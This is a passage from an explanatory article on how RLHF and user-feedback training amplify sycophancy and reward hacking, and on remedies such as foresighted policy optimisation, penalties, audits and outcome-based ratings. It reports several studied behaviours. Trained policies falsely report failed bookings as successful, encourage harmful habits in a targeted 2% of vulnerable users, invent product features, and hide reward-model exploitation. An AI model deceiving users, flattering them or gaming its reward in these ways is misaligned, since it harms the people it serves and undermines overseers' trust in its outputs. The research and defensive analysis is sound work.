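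Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can turn a mild preference for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in a share p of its responses. If agreeing responses all score Δ higher than responses that correct the user, the share after training is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

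where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response in 62% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a score gap of 0.5. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time and β is 0.5, the trained policy agrees 54% of the time. With β at 0.1, it agrees 98% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same raters wouldn't help, because the reward model would only learn their 62% preference more precisely.

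The effect depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the share rises to just under 3% with β at 0.5. Real scores also vary within each group, so the effect depends on each group's average of e^(r/β). This average gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few responses that agree and score very high can make agreement more common even if corrections score better on average.

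Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, public reward models scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others. Across all the questions, a policy trained with PPO agreed with users' mistakes more often than the model did before preference training.

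Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that matches it. They have not tested this. If they are right, the effect is most direct in users' ratings, but it also applies to ratings from the paid annotators at Anthropic and Meta who judged replies to their own messages.

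Real users may also reward responses that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users, for instance by distorting their view of reality or leading them to act against their own values. For every type of risk in the study, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, but a pipeline that trains on ratings learns only from the people who give them.

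#### Targeting a few users

A small group of such users can be enough to teach a policy harmful behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest responses. Language models simulated the users. (Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment.)

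In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, users described harmful habits to a chatbot acting as a therapist and gave it good ratings if it encouraged those habits.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy scenario reward such encouragement. The policy learned to recognise these users from what they had said about themselves, and encouraged only them. This strategy earns the highest reward because treating 2% of users differently doesn't reduce the reward from the other 98%. It also hardly affects overall figures. If the share of good ratings from the vulnerable users rose from 50% to 100%, the average across all users would rise by one percentage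 point. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the policy scored about the same as the starting model.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding conventional safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some scenarios. But in the booking scenario, the policy stopped lying about its success and started talking users out of the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

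The simulated users were probably easier to manipulate than most people, and the share of real users who would reward such behaviour is unknown. But the policy can target them even if they are few. Paid annotators are harder to target because the policy usually knows nothing about who will judge its response.

### When the policy shapes its judge's training data

Accurate judgments don't guarantee an accurate reward model either. In each round, developers retrain the reward model on responses the policy wrote, so a change to the policy affects its future scores in two ways. It changes the responses, and it changes the reward model that will score them. Gauthier and colleagues separate the two effects:

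$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

θ stands for the policy's weights and φ for the reward model's. J is the policy's average score minus the KL penalty, φ* is the reward model's weights after retraining on this policy's responses, and F is the value of J under the retrained reward model. PPO follows only the first term on the right, because it treats the reward model as fixed. The second term describes how the policy's responses will change its score by changing the reward model.

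This can lead to a failure that Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates. People give these responses low ratings and retraining corrects the scores, but by then the policy has begun to move towards other responses that few people have judged. If the reward model is too simple to represent true quality, correcting its scores for some responses can also make its scores for others worse.

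Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds an approximation of the missing term to each response's score. In the version for individual ratings, the corrected score is

$$r - \gamma\,(r - U)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r \rVert^2$$

where r is the reward model's score, U is the true quality, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor measures how much training on this response would change its score. Suppose a response scores 8 but deserves 5, the last factor is 1, and γ is 0.4. Its corrected score is 6.8. A response that scores 7.5 and deserves it keeps its score, so the policy now favours the better response.

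The approximation may be safer than the exact term. The exact term favours any response that would raise the policy's scores after retraining, whether or not the higher scores are accurate. A policy that followed it could in principle learn to write responses that cause the reward model to make errors in the policy's favour. The approximation rules this out by comparing each score with the true value, but this requires knowing U.

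Developers don't know U, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a practical form of the correction that compares the two latest versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the reward model was probably overrating it, so the correction lowers the score further.

#### The test on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues tested a version of FPO for comparisons on Llama-3.2-1B. At each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight responses to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the FPO correction. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B simulated the annotator. They compared the trained policies on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Qwen3.5-9B as judge.

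| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Practical FPO, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences, against practical FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% result required the simulated annotator's true preferences for every candidate response, and a pipeline that had those wouldn't need a reward model. The practical version tied on 46% of the questions, and its win rate is 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win. Gauthier and colleagues report a p-value of 0.029 from a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test, which also allows for the method making things worse, would give about 0.057, so the advantage could be due to chance. Each policy also comes from a single training run.

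Even the stronger result is hard to interpret because the annotator was the same model from which the policy had started, and it rated responses by the probability it assigned to them. FPO with true preferences may therefore have won partly by keeping the policy close to the starting model. The evaluation didn't include the starting model, so it can't rule this out.

#### Why other simulations looked better

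In Wolf and colleagues' simulations, retraining narrowed the gap between the reward model and the annotator over several rounds. Gauthier and colleagues' smaller experiments suggest why the results differ. In their artificial task, the policy chose ten numbers and a formula gave the true quality. Standard training collapsed when the reward model had two layers of 32 units, but enlarging the layers to 256 units largely prevented the collapse.

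Keeping the full history of old data also helped, letting standard training approach the best result. Increasing the number of stored responses from 1 to 500 did not reliably prevent collapse. Pooling all the comparisons also worked best for Wolf and colleagues. The Llama experiment had neither protection, since it trained only the reward model's final layer and used each comparison once. For most teams, a larger reward model and a complete store of old comparisons are therefore better first steps than FPO.

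Retraining can leave part of an error in place or make the model worse in other ways. Hahm and colleagues found that repeated rounds reduced a bias that RLHF had amplified, but also lowered response quality. Making the reward model agree more closely with the annotator's judgments is an improvement only if those judgments are right.

### User selection as an implicit reward

Developers can train on people's preferences without collecting any ratings. Users post some of a model's answers online and discard others, and developers later train a new model on web text that includes the posted answers. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proves that fine-tuning a model only on the answers people keep moves its weights in the same direction as a simple form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each answer kept and 0 for each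 one discarded.

Their experiment shows how much this selection can improve a model when it is accurate. A program stood in for users by checking a 4-billion-parameter model's solutions to planning puzzles, and each new generation trained on the correct solutions collected so far. After five generations, the model solved more than twice as many puzzles of each of the three types as it had at the start.

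Real users select for other things as well. Suppose they share flattering answers twice as often as plain ones, and each new model reproduces the mix of answers they shared. If 10% of the first model's answers are flattering, that proportion rises to 18% in the next generation and 78% after five. Real training data also includes text that people wrote, which would slow this increase. Corrêa and colleagues warn that developers can't easily inspect or control such a reward, and that it may work against a model's safety training.

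### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is to give the reward model and the policy the information they need. Each of Chandna and colleagues' training runs with full stories used eight A100 processors for about three days, which costs about $1,150 at an assumed $2 per processor-hour. By comparison, 4,000 comparisons at $0.30 each cost $1,200.

Better human judgments cost much more. Wen and colleagues consider experts without a time limit too expensive for large-scale training. They paid their readers $3 for each correct three-minute judgment and $1.50 for each wrong one. At $3 each, 20,000 judgments would cost $60,000, ten times as much as at the 2023 price, and these readers were still wrong about half the time after the model was trained. Developers can spend less on experts by having them judge only a sample, then use it to measure how often the ordinary labels are wrong.

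Language models can also help evaluators by criticising an answer, writing tests for a program or arguing the opposing case. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant that shares the policy's training may make the same mistakes.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest change that stops training from making agreement more common. In the earlier example, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the score gap and brings the rate of agreement back from 54% to 30%, but doesn't remove the sycophancy that was already there. The method needs a detector that recognises both the user's mistake and the response's agreement with it, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. They did not test their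 penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

#### Audits that training doesn't use

An audit can reveal faults that don't show up in users' ratings, as long as developers don't also train on its results. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when A/B tests look good. These checks delay releases, and developers sometimes have to give up an update that users like because a few testers have doubts about it.

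Random sampling is a weak way to detect a model that targets vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 400 conversations will include only about eight of theirs. Auditors need to sample separately from groups that may be at risk, using conversations like those in training. Williams and colleagues note that usually only the developer can do this, because outsiders don't have the training prompts.

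Researchers can practise audits on models with known faults. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a model that exploits the biases of reward models while hiding that it does so (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Four human teams had investigated the original version. But success on a planted fault may not carry over to other faults. Wen and colleagues tried to detect incorrect programs from a model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model.

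#### Waiting for the outcome

Developers can also ask people to judge a response after seeing its consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant could see each product's features, but the shopper had to rely on what the assistant said. Llama 3.1 70B played the shopper and rated the service. The true value of a purchase was −1 if the product lacked a feature the shopper needed. Otherwise, the value was higher the closer the price was to that of the cheapest suitable product, up to a maximum of 1.

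When the simulated shopper gave a rating straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction, but the true value fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When the shopper gave a rating only after learning whether the product met its needs, satisfaction and true value both rose. In an online study, real people also made better choices and were more satisfied with the assistant trained on these later ratings.

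The method works because the simulator determines the outcome without using the assistant's claims, so exaggerating no longer earns a better rating. It needs extra computation for each simulated outcome and a reliable source of facts. A table of product features can easily provide those facts, but no such table exists for most personal advice.

Using real outcomes removes the need for a simulator but delays the feedback. A rating collected on the day of departure would expose the assistant that lied about booking a trip. By then, the policy may have changed many times, and the feedback would apply to responses it no longer produces. A week's wait would span more than 30 of Cursor's five-hour training cycles.
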